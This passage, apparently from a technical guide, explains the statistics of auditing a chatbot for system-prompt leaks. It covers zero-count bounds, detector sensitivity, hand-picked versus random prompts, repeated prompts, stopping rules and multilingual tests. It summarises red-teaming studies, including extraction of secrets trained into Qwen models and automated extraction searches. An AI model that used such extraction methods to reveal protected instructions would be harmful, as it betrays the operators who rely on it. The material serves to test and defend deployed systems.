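The 95 per cent confidence level is also a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends the full formula over the rule of three partly because it works at any confidence level. To use another level, the auditor replaces 0.05 with the error they will accept. The shop's 300 tests give a bound of 0.76 per cent at 90 per cent confidence and 1.52 per cent at 99 per cent. An auditor should choose the level before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick the one that gives the more favourable bound.

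### Other ways to calculate it

Statistical software offers several intervals for a proportion, and they disagree most when the count is zero:

| Method | Upper limit, 0 of 40 | Upper limit, 0 of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided | 7.2% | 0.99% |
| Exact, two-sided | 8.8% | 1.22% |
| Wilson, one-sided | 6.3% | 0.89% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 8.8% | 1.26% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 7.0% | 0.99% |

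The exact one-sided bound and two-sided interval are both Clopper–Pearson. A two-sided interval divides the 5 per cent error equally between rates that are too high and rates that are too low. When there are no leaks, the lower end is zero and cannot be wrong, so half of the allowance is unused and the upper end is a one-sided bound at 97.5 per cent confidence. Both versions are valid, but a reader who compares two audits needs to know which one each auditor used.

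The Wilson interval rests on a normal approximation and works well for proportions that are well away from zero. When no leaks are observed, its upper limit is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.645 for a one-sided 95 per cent bound and 1.96 for a two-sided interval. The one-sided bound is then too low. If the true leak rate were 6.4 per cent, 40 tests would produce no leaks 7.1 per cent of the time, so the auditor would wrongly report an upper bound of 6.3 per cent more often than the promised 5 per cent.

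Auditors of AI systems use the exact one-sided bound. Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, studied assistants in which a small model on the user's device reads a private document while a larger model in the cloud helps write the answer. They hid a six-digit code in the documents and checked whether it reached the cloud by any route other than the answer. With their own design, the code leaked this way in none of the 48 sessions in which the user asked for it, and they reported an upper bound of 6.1 per cent. The one-sided Wilson formula would have given 5.3 per cent. A rival design, in which the small model sends its drafts to the cloud for approval, leaked the whole code in 5 of the 48 sessions.

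A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the leak rate is below some limit, which is usually what people want to know. It needs a prior (how likely each leak rate seemed before the tests). With a uniform prior, which makes all rates from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, the 95 per cent limit after *n* clean tests is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)). This is the exact bound for *n* + 1 clean tests, so the two limits nearly agree.

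The agreement depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100 per cent and lowers the shop's limit from 0.99 to about 0.64 per cent. Or suppose an auditor starts with a 50 per cent probability that the chatbot never leaks on any prompt in the list, and spreads the other half evenly over all rates. After 300 clean tests, that auditor would be 99.7 per cent sure that the leak rate is exactly zero. This certainty arises because the prior makes frequent leaks the main alternative to no leaks, and 300 clean tests easily rule out frequent leaks. That prior is a poor choice for a chatbot that might leak very rarely. The exact bound is safer to publish because it doesn't depend on a prior.

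### The bound for the shop

The shop's bound of 0.99 per cent still allows about 990 leaks in every 100,000 single-message extraction attempts. It does not apply to ordinary chats, such as customers asking where their parcel is, because the tests were all extraction requests. If the shop gets ten extraction attempts a day, a leak rate just under the bound would mean about one leak every ten days. Both estimates assume that customers' extraction attempts are of the same kinds as those on the auditor's list, in the same proportions.

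The auditor drew 30 prompts from each of ten languages instead of drawing 300 from the whole list, so the chance of a leak may differ from one group of tests to the next. The bound still holds for the overall average. If the chances vary around an average of *p*, the probability that all the tests come out clean is never more than (1 − *p*)ⁿ, because a geometric mean can't exceed an arithmetic mean. For example, if one language leaked at 10 per cent and the other nine never did, the average would be 1 per cent. The audit would come out clean with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2 per cent, against 4.9 per cent if every language leaked at 1 per cent. (A bound for any single language rests on only 30 tests and is much weaker.)

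A detector that misses leaks weakens the bound further. If its sensitivity is *s*, a test produces a flagged leak with probability *s* × *p*, so seeing no flags limits *s* × *p* to *u* and the leak rate itself to

*p* ≤ *u*/*s*.

With a sensitivity of 0.8, the shop's bound rises from 0.99 to 1.24 per cent. The formula also assumes a detector without false alarms, which is harmless when the count is zero because false alarms can only add flags. Low sensitivity has a much larger effect. The canary search that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested found 8 per cent of leaks, and an auditor who used only a detector that weak would have a bound of 12.4 per cent after 300 tests with no flags.

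The auditor usually has only an estimate of the detector's sensitivity. A detector that caught 47 of 50 known leaks could have a true sensitivity as low as about 0.84, the lower limit of the 95 per cent interval. A simple way to allow for this is to split the 5 per cent error equally between the leak count and the sensitivity estimate. The zero-count bound at 97.5 per cent confidence is 1.22 per cent, and the lower limit for sensitivity is already a 97.5 per cent limit. Dividing 1.22 per cent by 0.84 gives an upper bound on the leak rate of about 1.5 per cent, which is valid at 95 per cent confidence overall, though a little pessimistic.

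Medical reviewers face the same problem. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before interpreting a count of zero. A trial that relied on patients to volunteer their symptoms is like an audit with an insensitive detector. If the detector cannot recognise the discount rule in Finnish at all, clean Finnish tests give no bound on Finnish leaks, however many are run.

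### When the auditor picks the prompts by hand

Everything above depends on random selection. Suppose a list contains 1,000 extraction requests, of which 100 always work, so the leak rate is 10 per cent. A random sample of 300 would almost certainly include some of the 100. An auditor who picks the 300 best-known requests, which developers have probably trained their models to refuse, might miss all 100. The formula would still produce 0.99 per cent, about a tenth of the true rate.

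Many auditors choose the prompts they consider most dangerous instead of sampling at random. If none of them causes a leak, the result seems stronger than a clean random sample, since the remaining prompts should be less likely to cause one. This may well be right, but it depends on the auditor's skill at recognising dangerous prompts, which the test results don't measure. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test that the security company Quarkslab ran on a customer-support assistant. After 130 failed attempts, the next one disclosed hidden content, though the system prompt itself never came out. The formula would have given a bound of 2.3 per cent after the 130 failures, but that number would have been meaningless because the tester chose each attempt and changed approach along the way.

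Selection can also push the rate up. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 936 office tasks to test whether AI agents disclose personal data they come across while working. They ran each candidate task on one agent first and kept only those on which it leaked. The agents they then evaluated leaked on between 32.5 and 94.4 per cent of tasks in a single run of each. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for the lowest rate is narrow, from 29.6 to 35.5 per cent, but it describes only tasks that had already caused one agent to leak. The rate on ordinary office work would presumably be lower, and the interval does not show how much lower.

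If 300 fixed, hand-picked prompts produce no leaks and the replies are independent of one another, the average leak probability of those prompts is below 0.99 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The inequality that justified the ten-language sample also applies here, even though each prompt has its own leak probability. The bound is useful to an operator who runs the same set after every software update, but it is not evidence about prompts outside the set.

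The replies may not be independent, though. If the service blocks an account after ten suspicious messages, later tests from that account will show no leaks, whatever they contain. Mandap and colleagues warn that test documents with a common author or source prompt can break the independence that the formula requires, and the same is true of test prompts. If an auditor rewords 30 prompts to make 300, the evidence may be closer to that from 30 tests than from 300.

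The auditor also has to set the number of tests beforehand and report every audit. Suppose the shop's leak rate is 1 per cent and it commissions 20 audits of 300 tests. The chance that at least one of them comes out clean is about 63 per cent, and if the shop published only that one, its bound would be false. The shop can make a similar mistake innocently if it revises its system prompt after each leak and then sends the same 300 prompts again. It has then adjusted the system prompt until those particular tests pass, so a clean result is weak evidence about the rest of the list. The final audit needs a fresh random sample.

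### What a clean sample of 256 can miss

An auditor normally never learns what a sample missed. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses Versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, designed an experiment in which they could. They trained invented 16-character secrets into two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and then trained the models to refuse to disclose them, at three levels of thoroughness. Each version of each model had eight secrets, which gave 48 targets, each being one secret in one trained model. The secrets were in the models' weights, while a system prompt is in the input, but the sampling problem is the same.

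For each target, Feng and Stiller built a list of all 4,096 prompts that combine one of eight role framings, one of eight requests, one of eight output forms and one of eight kinds of pressure. The models always chose the most probable next token, so the replies had no deliberate randomness. The detector searched each reply for the complete secret, including in one common encoding. As a control, they ran the lists on the two original models, which had never seen the secrets, and found no leaks.

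When the prompts were sent one at a time, 30 of the 48 targets leaked on at least one prompt and 18 on none. Among the 30 that leaked, the number of leaking prompts ranged from 1 to 722. Thirteen of them leaked on seven prompts or fewer, including four that leaked on just one.

Feng and Stiller then calculated how often a random sample would have missed all the leaks in each target. If *w* of the *N* prompts leak and the auditor picks *B* different prompts at random, the chance of missing every leak is

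C(*N* − *w*, *B*) / C(*N*, *B*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. For 256 prompts out of 4,096, this is 93.75 per cent when one prompt leaks and about 64 per cent when seven do. Averaged over the 30 leaking targets, the expected share of complete misses is 41.06 per cent, or about 12 targets. The 13 targets with few leaks account for more than 10 of those 12.

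The sample sizes needed to do better are discouraging:

| Leaking prompts out of 4,096 | Random prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3,892 |
| 7 | 1,426 |
| 20 | 569 |

These results are consistent with the zero-count bound. After 256 clean independent tests the bound is 1.16 per cent, which allows up to 47 leaking prompts among the 4,096. Since an auditor would not repeat a prompt, Feng and Stiller also calculate the limit for distinct prompts, which is slightly tighter at 46. In their complete counts, 20 of the 30 leaking targets had 46 leaking prompts or fewer. An auditor who drew a clean sample from one of these would have been right to report "at most 46" but wrong to report "none". For the other ten, a clean sample had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

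The observed leak rates are a reason to distrust the uniform prior. Of the 30 targets that leaked at all, 13 had leak rates of 0.17 per cent (seven prompts in 4,096) or lower. The uniform prior gives rates that low a probability of only 0.17 per cent.

Using earlier leaks to choose prompts did little to reduce the chance of missing a leaking target. One method that Feng and Stiller tried favoured prompts that shared components with those that had already leaked. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28 per cent of a target's leaking prompts, against an expected 6 per cent for random selection. But it found no leaks in 43 per cent of leaking targets, about the same as random selection. The method has no leaks to guide its choices until it finds the first one, and by then the target has already failed the audit.

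An automated search that rewrites prompts according to how close the replies come to the secret does get feedback before the first success. Feng and Stiller ran one on 423 combinations of a secret and a trained model. On average, it had failed to extract 82 per cent of the secrets after 16 prompts each, and 51 per cent after 256. They could compare 30 targets with the complete check. The search had failed on 15 of these, but 10 of the 15 leaked on at least one prompt in the list of 4,096. The two experiments used different prompts, so this does not measure the search's error rate, but it shows that 256 failures from a search with feedback are still weak evidence of safety.

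Even a check of the complete list can miss a leaking target. Feng and Stiller ran the whole list twice, once with the model processing prompts in groups of eight and once with prompts sent singly. The total number of leaks hardly changed, at 2,489 and 2,485, but of the 2,658 cases in which a prompt leaked in at least one run, 342 (about one in eight) leaked in only one. One target's only leaking prompt leaked in the grouped run but not when sent singly, so the count of leaking targets fell from 31 to 30. The automated search had also extracted that target's secret.

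When Feng and Stiller repeated the single run in the same order, every reply was identical, so the difference seems to come from how the computer processed the prompts. They do not claim to have isolated the cause, since the two runs also used different software paths. Processing prompts together can change rounding errors, which may be enough to change which of two closely matched tokens the model picks. The shop's auditor cannot control this, because a commercial service typically processes a customer's message alongside other people's. A chatbot that passes a complete check in the laboratory could still leak on the same list of prompts when it is live.

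The complete checks cover two models from one family, with a single round of training for each version, although the automated search ran on a wider range of models. Feng and Stiller did not establish whether the 18 targets that never leaked still knew their secrets, so some may have forgotten them. Forgetting cannot explain an absence of system-prompt leaks, because the software sends the prompt to the model with every message.

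### Why certifying every prompt is harder than finding one leak

Someone who finds a leak can share the prompt and the settings, and anyone else can confirm the leak by running the model once. (If the replies vary at random, they also need the random numbers used to generate that reply.) Someone who claims that no prompt leaks has no comparable evidence to share.

Suppose the auditor can only send prompts and see whether each reply leaks. After 4,095 clean replies from a list of 4,096 prompts, the last prompt could still leak. Feng and Stiller prove that any non-random method that is always right must check the whole list before declaring it safe. Random sampling avoids checking the whole list, but it only gives an upper limit on the share of prompts that leak, with a 5 per cent chance of error.

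An auditor can test every prompt on a list of 4,096, but not every prompt a customer might type. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts.

Having the model's weights does not solve the problem in general. Feng and Stiller consider any system that can compute its reply to a prompt in reasonable time. For such systems, deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but, as far as anyone knows, not always quick to find. Searching for a leak can therefore be very hard too. If a widely held assumption in computer science is true, no general method can supply a short, quickly verifiable proof that a system has no leaking prompt.

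Random replies make certification harder still. The shop might accept a leak rate below 1 per cent for each prompt. To check even one prompt, the certifier has to work out what share of all possible random outcomes produce a leak, and that share must be below 1 per cent for every prompt. Feng and Stiller show that, under the usual assumptions, this problem belongs to a harder class than certifying a system whose replies never vary.

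They also describe exceptions that depend on the structure of the system. For example, if a simplified language model combines information from the whole prompt only once, in its final step, a certifier can find the worst possible prompt without trying them all. Adding a second such step makes the general problem hard again, and the Qwen models in the experiments are much more complicated than either of these simplified models.

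The other exception is more useful to a shop. A filter outside the model can replace every reply that meets the definition of a leak with a fixed, harmless one. If the filter always runs and applies the definition correctly, no prompt can produce a leak in that sense, and the shop doesn't need sampling to establish this. The shop could use a filter to block the exact wording of its discount rule, but it would still need to test for paraphrases, because the filter blocks only what it recognises.

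## Repeated prompts, retests and the choice of sample size

The shop's bound of 0.99 per cent comes from 300 distinct prompts, each sent once. Collecting distinct prompts takes work, but resending one takes almost none. Suppose the auditor had drawn only 30 prompts from the list, sent each ten times, and again seen no leak. That would also give 300 replies, but the bound could be almost ten times higher.

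### Why ten replies are not ten tests

Some prompts are far more likely to cause a leak than others. A clean first reply is evidence that the prompt is harmless, so nine more replies to the same prompt will probably be clean too. They add less information than replies to nine new prompts would.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike the replies to one prompt are. Score each reply 1 for a leak and 0 otherwise, draw a prompt at random and send it twice. The correlation between the two scores is

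ρ = (variance of the per-prompt leak probabilities) / (*L* × (1 − *L*)),

where *L* is the leak rate. If the first reply leaks, the second leaks with probability *L* + ρ(1 − *L*).

Chatbots with the same leak rate can have any correlation between repeats of a prompt, from 0 to 1. For the earlier list of 1,000 prompts with a leak rate of 0.5 per cent, the correlation is 0 if all the prompts leak equally often, about 0.5 if ten of them leak half the time, and 1 if five of them always leak. In the last case, sending each prompt ten times gives no more information than sending it once.

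If replies to the same prompt are uncorrelated, the auditor has 300 independent tests and the bound is 0.99 per cent. If their correlation is 1, there are only 30 independent tests and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent. The higher bound is safe whatever the correlation, because the first replies to the 30 prompts are independent tests, and they are all clean if all 300 replies are clean.

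The 0.99 per cent bound is still correct for the average of those 30 prompts, as long as the replies vary independently each time the auditor sends one. Generalizing from the 30 prompts to the whole list raises the bound. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes the same distinction for question-and-answer tests of AI models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, it separates accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and warns that the two need different calculations.

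### Bounds for a correlation in between

For a correlation between 0 and 1, the auditor needs a model of how leak probabilities vary across prompts. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1. The number of leaks among *m* replies to one prompt then follows a beta-binomial distribution, and the probability of no leak in *m* replies is

P₀ = (1 − *L*) × (1 − *L* × *s*/(*s* + 1)) × … × (1 − *L* × *s*/(*s* + *m* − 1)), with *s* = (1 − ρ)/ρ.

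Each factor is the chance that the next reply is clean, given that all the earlier ones were. At a correlation of 0.3, *s* is 2.33. The first reply leaks with probability *L*, the second with probability 0.7*L* if the first was clean, and the tenth with probability about 0.21*L* if the first nine were clean. These ten probabilities add up to about 4.3*L*, so ten replies to one prompt are about as likely to reveal a leak as 4.3 independent tests. Setting P₀³⁰ equal to 0.05 and solving for *L* gives a bound of 2.3 per cent.

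A cruder method divides the number of replies by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

a correction that survey statisticians use when they interview several people in one household. Here it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 300 replies become about 81, and the bound becomes 3.6 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this substitution a first-order heuristic and recommends the beta-binomial model.

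The two methods differ because the design effect describes the variance of the leak count. A prompt that leaks six times in ten adds a lot to that variance, but one leak is enough to rule out a clean result. Repeats are therefore somewhat more useful for finding a first leak than for estimating a leak rate, and the design effect does not reflect this.

The 2.3 per cent bound still assumes that leak rates follow a beta distribution across prompts. If about a tenth of prompts leaked a third of the time and the others never did, the correlation would again be about 0.3, but the bound would be 3.1 per cent. An auditor who reports the beta-binomial figure should also state this assumption.

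An auditor cannot estimate the correlation ρ from an audit that found no leaks, because the estimate depends on whether leaks cluster on certain prompts. If a chatbot's leak rate is tiny, thirty prompts sent ten times each will usually produce no leaks, whatever the correlation. The auditor can use a value from elsewhere, such as an earlier version of the chatbot that did leak, but that value may not be right for the chatbot being audited.

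Evidence from related tasks suggests that a correlation of 0.3 may be optimistic. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven open models judge whether answers matched a reference, with ten judgments per answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the within-item correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Using the design effect, ten judgments were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Judging an answer is a different task from keeping a secret, but if the shop's correlation were 0.7, the beta-binomial bound would be 4.9 per cent.

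Refusals are closer to the shop's problem. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with varying temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests drew replies with different labels (refusal, partial compliance or compliance). Even at temperature zero, which should remove deliberate randomness, 5 to 12 per cent changed label, though some of those changes came from inconsistent judging. So most prompts behaved as if the correlation were 1, but the labels of a sizeable minority varied between repeats. Feng and Stiller's leak tests came nearer to a correlation of 1, since sending the prompts again in the same order reproduced every reply.

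Without a trustworthy value for ρ, the shop's auditor should report 9.5 per cent.

### New prompts or more repeats

The way to avoid the problem is to send more distinct prompts. This is what 300 messages buy, if none of them draws a leak:

| Design | Bound, correlation 0.3 (beta-binomial) | Bound, correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, once each | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 100 prompts, 3 times each | 1.3% | 2.95% |
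| 60 prompts, 5 times each | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| 30 prompts, 10 times each | 2.3% | 9.5% |

Every row except the first depends on the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, an auditor with 30 prompts would have to send each one about 130 times, nearly 4,000 messages in all, to get the 1 per cent bound that 299 distinct prompts give.

The same advice holds when the aim is to estimate a rate. With *m* replies to each prompt and *T* replies in total, the variance of the estimate is

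(*m* × *V*_between + *V*_within) / *T*,

where *V*_between is the variance between prompts and *V*_within is the average variance between replies to the same prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this form for a measure of how similar two models are. For a fixed *T*, only the first term depends on *m*, and it is smallest when *m* is 1. For leaks, *V*_between is ρ*L*(1 − *L*) and *V*_within is (1 − ρ)*L*(1 − *L*), which turns the formula into *L*(1 − *L*)/*T* multiplied by the design effect.

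*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls in an evaluation where differences between test items produced about 80 per cent of the variance. Sending every item three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of a plan that first used all the available items and then varied the wording of the instructions.

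That plan assumes that a new prompt costs no more than another reply to an old one. If it costs more, some repetition is worthwhile. In two-stage sampling, the standard formula for the best number of replies per prompt is the square root of (*c* × (1 − ρ)/ρ), where *c* is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of a message. If a new prompt costs as much as ten messages and ρ is 0.3, the best number is about five. "Best" here means minimising the variance of an estimated rate, and the auditor needs a value for ρ to use the formula.

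Repeats also become useful once the auditor has sent every item on the list. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance for a sample of *M* items from a list of *N*₀. The part due to differences between items is multiplied by 1 − *M*/*N*₀, which is zero when *M* = *N*₀, so only repeats can reduce the remaining noise.

Larsen's recommendation of up to ten replies per prompt differs from the advice above because he wants the right label for each individual prompt. An auditor who asks about the worst case has the same aim, and needs a great many repeats. Ten clean replies to one prompt show only that its leak probability is below 26 per cent. Showing that every prompt on a list of 1,000 is below 1 per cent would take 299 clean replies to each, or 299,000 messages, and each bound would still have its own 5 per cent chance of error. Once a prompt has leaked, repeating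 it takes few messages and shows whether a customer would need one attempt or fifty.

### How many tests

An auditor who wants a bound of *u* from a clean audit can turn the zero-count formula round and solve for the number of tests:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *u*).

| Target bound | Clean independent tests needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The shop's 300 tests are therefore just enough to claim a rate below 1 per cent. Kaur compared eight public test sets for AI safety with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 items, but the largest has 2,100, so none is large enough to show that a rate is below 0.1 per cent.

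The table assumes a perfect detector. With one that catches 80 per cent of leaks, the 299 tests become 373.

The formula also does not account for the chance that a good chatbot fails. A bot with a leak rate of 0.1 per cent, ten times better than a 1 per cent target, would get through 299 tests without a leak only 74 per cent of the time. The shop can reduce this risk by allowing one leak, which requires 473 tests for the same claim but lets the good bot pass 92 per cent of the time. Whether the shop can accept a known leaking prompt is a business question, but the arithmetic is valid only if it decides before the audit starts.

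Kaur suggests choosing a sample size by asking how far a clean result should change someone's mind. If the leak rate is either 1 per cent or 0.5 per cent, each clean test is slightly more likely under the lower rate. It takes 138 clean tests to shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of two, and 458 to shift them by a factor of ten. The required factor depends on the cost of each mistake. If the shop thought both rates equally likely at the start, and launching the worse bot would cost it a hundred times as much as an unnecessary delay, it would need a factor of 100, or 915 clean tests. The 300 clean tests shift the odds by a factor of about 4.5, which is decent evidence but much weaker than "95 per cent confidence" might suggest.

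### Stopping early

The zero-count bound stays valid if an auditor who plans 300 tests stops at the first leak. Auditors report the bound only after 300 clean tests, and the chance of that result does not depend on whether they would have continued after a leak. However, an auditor who stops early should not report one divided by the number of tests as the leak rate, because this can overstate it. If the true rate is 1 per cent, about a third of audits find their first leak within 40 tests, which would give an estimate of at least 2.5 per cent.

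Auditors can check the number of leaks during testing without raising the risk of a false claim, as long as that number is still zero. A chatbot that leaks 1 per cent of the time would have to pass 299 tests in a row before an auditor could falsely claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its leak rate is below 1 per cent. The chance of that is less than 5 per cent, however often the auditor checks.

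An ordinary confidence interval can fail when the results determine when testing stops, as when an auditor sees a leak and keeps testing until the rate looks acceptable. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such an interval has its stated coverage only if the number of tests is fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each number of tests, built so that with 95 per cent probability all of them contain the true rate. The auditor can therefore check the results after every reply and stop at any point.

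*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) spreads the 5 per cent error over all possible looks at the data. The interval after *n* tests gets a share of 6 × 0.05/(π²*n*²), and these shares add up to 5 per cent over all values of *n*. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus √(ln(2/share)/(2*n*)). It is valid for any leak rate, but it is unnecessarily wide when leaks are rare. After 300 tests without a leak, its upper limit is still 16 per cent, because the formula does not use the fact that rates near zero have a small variance.

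Planning a few looks in advance works much better. Suppose the auditor checks the results only after 100, 300 and 1,000 tests. Dividing the 5 per cent error allowance equally among the three looks, and using the exact Clopper–Pearson bound at each, keeps the total error below 5 per cent. With one leak in 300 tests, the upper bound at the second look is 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for an audit with a single look.

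All of these methods assume that early and late tests are alike. If the auditor puts the crude requests first and stops halfway, the subtle ones go untested. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a study of stopping rules for model evaluations, therefore requires a random order. It notes that Inspect, a widely used evaluation framework, offers shuffling but does not turn it on by default.

### Repeating an audit until it passes

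A chatbot with a leak rate of 1 per cent gets through a 100-test audit without a leak 37 per cent of the time. If the supplier runs up to five such audits and stops at the first clean one, it will get a pass about 90 per cent of the time, and allowing more audits raises that chance further.

The bound also fails more often. If the true rate is 3 per cent, a single audit of 100 tests would support a false claim of "below 2.95 per cent" about 5 per cent of the time, and the best of five such audits would do so about 22 per cent of the time.

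If the bot has not changed between attempts, the remedy is to pool the results. Four audits with one leak each and a fifth with none make 500 tests with four leaks. If the shop has repaired the bot after each failure, pooling is wrong because the earlier tests were run on earlier versions of the bot. But the shop still has several chances of a lucky pass. It can correct for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and dividing the allowed error probability among them. With five attempts and a 1 per cent error probability for each, claiming a leak rate below 1 per cent takes 459 clean tests instead of 299.

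For an open-ended series of repairs, the auditor can apply the shares from the confidence sequence above to attempts instead of tests. The first attempt then needs 348 clean tests, the second 486 and the third 567. Each attempt also needs a fresh random sample of prompts.

### When the service changes during the audit

A live service can change without notice. Developers commonly release a model as a succession of snapshots (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks*, 2026), and the company that hosts the model can change how it runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, lists lower numerical precision, software bugs and configuration changes by the provider as causes of altered behaviour that summary scores may not reveal (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*,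 2026). Its guidance covers capability tests and excludes red-teaming, but the same changes could affect a leak test, which uses the same servers.

The auditor can check for changes to the service by sending the same few ordinary questions at the start, middle and end of the audit. If the style or content of the replies shifts abruptly, the earlier tests may describe an older version. If the shop's service changed after test 150, for example, the 150 clean tests on the new version would support a bound no lower than 2.0 per cent.

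Caching is a problem mainly for repeated prompts. Some services store the reply to a message and return it when the same message arrives again. Ten requests then produce one reply and nine copies, and the correlation is 1 whatever the model would have done. Word-for-word identical replies that arrive unusually fast are a warning sign. (Model providers also offer "prompt caching", which stores intermediate calculations for the input. The model still writes a new reply each time, so this kind is harmless here.)

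Rate limits and faults can be mistaken for tests without a leak. When an auditor sends messages too quickly, the service returns an error, and a script that searches replies for the discount rule will record "no leak". If 40 of the shop's 300 tests failed like this, only 260 tests count and the bound rises to 1.15 per cent. Zhang and Martinez had a similar problem, because 5.8 per cent of their 52,500 judgments contained no readable verdict. They recomputed their error rates with those cases counted as positive, counted as negative and left out, and the total error rate moved by at most 0.061. For the shop, 40 errors counted as leaks would dominate the result, so it is better to resend the failed messages under a rule fixed beforehand.

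Leaving errors out is safe only if they are unrelated to leaks. A reply that recites a long system prompt may be more likely than a short refusal to hit a length limit or time out, so the auditor should check whether errors cluster on particular prompts.

New accounts keep earlier chats from affecting later replies, unless the service links the accounts by network address or payment card. The auditor can end each session with a normal question about a delivery. If the bot refuses that too, the service has probably restricted the account, and the refusals just before that question are not evidence about the system prompt.

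### What to record and when a result expires

Kaur examined Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful replies for four of 328 prompts. The testers drew five replies per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful replies. Outside readers therefore cannot calculate the share of replies that were harmful, even though replies are what users receive. If one harmful reply was enough to count a prompt, the total could be anywhere from 4 to 20. In nine such documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and none with a measure of how the replies depended on one another.

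For each test, the shop's auditor should keep the prompt and its place on the list, the full reply, the time, the account, any error or retry, and the detector's label. The record of the audit as a whole needs:

- the planned number of tests and the stopping rule, written down before the first message
- the number of distinct prompts and of replies to each, with the correlation assumed in any bound
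- every earlier audit of the same bot, including trial runs and failures
- the versions of the system prompt, the model, the filter and the detector, as far as the shop can supply them

Kaur would add a positive control by sending the same prompts to a copy of the bot that is known to leak. If 300 prompts fail to get the discount rule out of a copy with no confidentiality instruction, their failure against the real bot is very weak evidence that it won't leak the rule.

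The 300 replies do not indicate how long the result will hold. It stops being valid when the shop edits the system prompt, the supplier replaces the model, or someone alters the filter, the tools or the documents that the bot can read. Even if the bot does not change, the result becomes outdated as new extraction methods appear that the test did not include. A supplier may not announce its changes, so the shop should also set a date for a retest.

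Between full audits, a smaller check can catch a sudden rise in the leak rate. If the shop sends 59 fresh random prompts every month and the rate jumps to 5 per cent, that month's check has a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one leak. A bot whose rate has stayed at 0.1 per cent will also produce a leak in about one check in 17, so a single leak is a reason to repeat the full audit but does not show that the bot has got worse.

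## Testing in several languages

The shop's chatbot passed 30 tests in each of ten languages. These results provide little evidence about whether the bot guards the discount rule as well in Thai as in English, because a bot that leaks fairly often in Thai could still pass 30 Thai tests. The auditor also has to decide what counts as a Thai test, since a single test can involve several languages.

### Four languages in one test

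These four languages can all differ:

- the language of the system prompt
- the language of the user's message
- the language in which the user asks for the reply
- the language in which the auditor calibrated the detector

A customer might write in Finnish to a bot with an English system prompt and ask for an answer in French. The auditor then checks that answer with a detector calibrated in English. Labelling the result "Finnish" omits the languages of the system prompt, the answer and the detector's calibration.

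Zhang, Zhou and Ergen (2025) point out in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* that operators with customers in many countries benefit from one system prompt that works in every language. Translating the prompt can change how well a model obeys it. *Imperative Interference* (2026) gave four models the same instructions in English, Mandarin, French and Spanish and scored how closely they followed them. Switching from English to Spanish lowered the average score of Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, by 13.8 per cent and raised Mistral's by 8.5 per cent. Haiku scored perfectly on one restriction in English and zero on the same one in Mandarin. An operator that keeps separate system prompts in ten languages therefore has ten confidentiality instructions to test.

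Users can also mix languages within a message. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) split 190 harmful requests into the words that ask for something and the content they ask for, then translated one part at a time into Chinese or Spanish and left the rest in English. Mistral Small 4 refused 13.7 percentage points more often when only the asking words were in Spanish than when only the content was. For GPT-5.4-mini, which refused almost everything, the gap was under two points. The content was usually longer than the asking words, so the amount of translated text differed too. Models may respond differently to extraction requests, but an auditor should at least record which language each part of a message is in.

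When each test involves several languages, breaking the results down by one of them doesn't isolate its effect. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports refusal rates by the language of the source text, the instruction and the output. According to the paper, these breakdowns overlap because every test fixes all three languages at once. To isolate the effect of the instruction language, the paper compares results on the same content.

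The shop's auditor can do the same by changing one language and holding the other three fixed. Crossing ten languages for the system prompt, the message and the reply would give 1,000 combinations, far too many for this audit. A more practical plan is to keep the system prompt as deployed, ask for most replies in the language of the message, and run a smaller set of tests that ask for a reply in a different language.

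### The same request in every language

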